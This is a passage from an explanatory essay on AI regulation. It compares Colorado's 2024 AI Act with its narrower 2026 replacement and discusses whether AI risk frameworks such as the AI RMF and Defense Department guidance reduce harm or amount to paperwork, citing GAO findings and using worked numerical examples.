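Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) attributes the repeal to extensive opposition from industry and a lawsuit by the AI company xAI. Governor Jared Polis had complained of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed the original act. The replacement removes the duties to run a risk-management programme and assess a system's impact. Unless a court blocks it, it will apply from 1 January 2027 to automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, loans and insurance.

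| | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Managing risk | Risk-management programme and impact assessments | Neither required |
| Opacity | Notices and disclosures | Notice before use, and an explanation within 30 days of an adverse decision |
| Testing | Partly through impact assessments | Developers must describe known limitations and risks |
| Oversight | A route to appeal, with human review where feasible | Meaningful human review where commercially reasonable |
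| Role of the AI RMF | Could support a legal defence | That defence has gone |

The new act gives people affected by a decision more specific help with opacity than the AI RMF does. If a lender recorded an applicant's income with a zero missing, the applicant can ask to see the data and have it corrected. But the applicant has no right to correct the model's score or prediction, and the developer does not have to reveal its code or trade secrets.

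The act also defines meaningful human review unusually clearly. The reviewer must be trained and have the authority to change the decision. They must also have the relevant evidence and enough information about the system, and must not simply defer to its output. These conditions cover most of what a supervisor needs, but they do not require that the reviewer have enough time, so a lender could appoint a qualified reviewer and still give that person 400 refusals a day to review.

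The requirements are weakest on testing. Developers have to describe the limitations they know about, so a developer that tests less will have fewer to describe. The old act's impact assessments would at least have required somebody to check for limitations.

Enforcement may be lenient at first. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and until 2030 a company will usually get 60 days to fix any violation that can be corrected. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) says in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber still wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties, because that promise would not bind the state. It also complains that the state has not estimated what the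 rules will cost.

### Has harm fallen?

No published study appears to have shown that organisations using the AI RMF or the Defense Department's guidance have fewer AI incidents than they would have had otherwise. This does not mean the frameworks fail, because hardly anyone has measured their effect. A simple comparison of incident counts could also give the wrong answer.

Suppose one bank follows a framework and wrongly refuses 80 people a year, while a similar bank without one wrongly refuses 100. The first bank reviews its refusals carefully and finds 60% of its mistakes, so it records 48 incidents. The second finds only 10% and records 10. The bank with the framework has done less harm but recorded nearly five times as many incidents.

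Comparing banks that adopted a framework with banks that didn't could also make the framework look better than it is. Banks with careful managers are probably more likely to adopt one, and they might have had fewer incidents anyway.

The evidence is better for some of the individual measures frameworks recommend. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, for instance, radiologists and software found more cancers under a carefully designed division of work. But that trial tested one design in one kind of work. A hospital could adopt the whole AI RMF and still choose a different design that makes its radiologists less attentive.

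### Is it only paperwork?

Critics argue that risk guidance can produce documents without changing anything else. Dhiman describes research that criticises the EU's AI Act for relying more on correct procedure than on continuing assessment of actual risks. Basumallik and colleagues similarly worry that the Pentagon's new committee on advanced AI could become a "box-checking exercise". Congress gave the committee no dedicated staff or budget and requires it to meet only quarterly, so it might meet three or four times before its report is due in January.

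GAO's findings give this charge some support. A department with five ethical principles, six tenets and 64 pieces of work still had projects whose staff could not name a matching requirement. A shortage of documents is unlikely to have been the main problem for those projects.

Defenders of the guidance can reply that it made the gaps visible. GAO could report that four projects had no matching requirements only because the Defense Department had written down what it wanted projects to do. Auditors at Homeland Security could likewise point to missing records about data because they were following a framework that included that check. Defenders can also repeat the Defense Department's argument that safeguards speed adoption, but GAO's survey did not test whether projects that followed the guidance moved faster.

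Making a practice compulsory may help, because overworked staff tend to drop whatever is optional. Officials at four agencies, including the Defense Department, told GAO that their policies did not require them to collect lessons learned from buying AI. GAO concluded that the agencies were missing chances to reuse good contract terms and avoid repeating mistakes. But even a compulsory form can end up containing nothing useful if nobody with authority reads it.

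Whether an assessment is worth its cost depends on how often it changes a decision for the better. If a system could cause £1 million of harm, a £2,000 assessment pays for itself by preventing that harm once in 500 assessments. If the system could cause only £10,000 of harm, the assessment would have to prevent it once in five. Critics of paperwork are therefore more likely to be right about a program that drafts routine letters than about one that picks targets, but nobody has published how often assessments prevent harm in either case.
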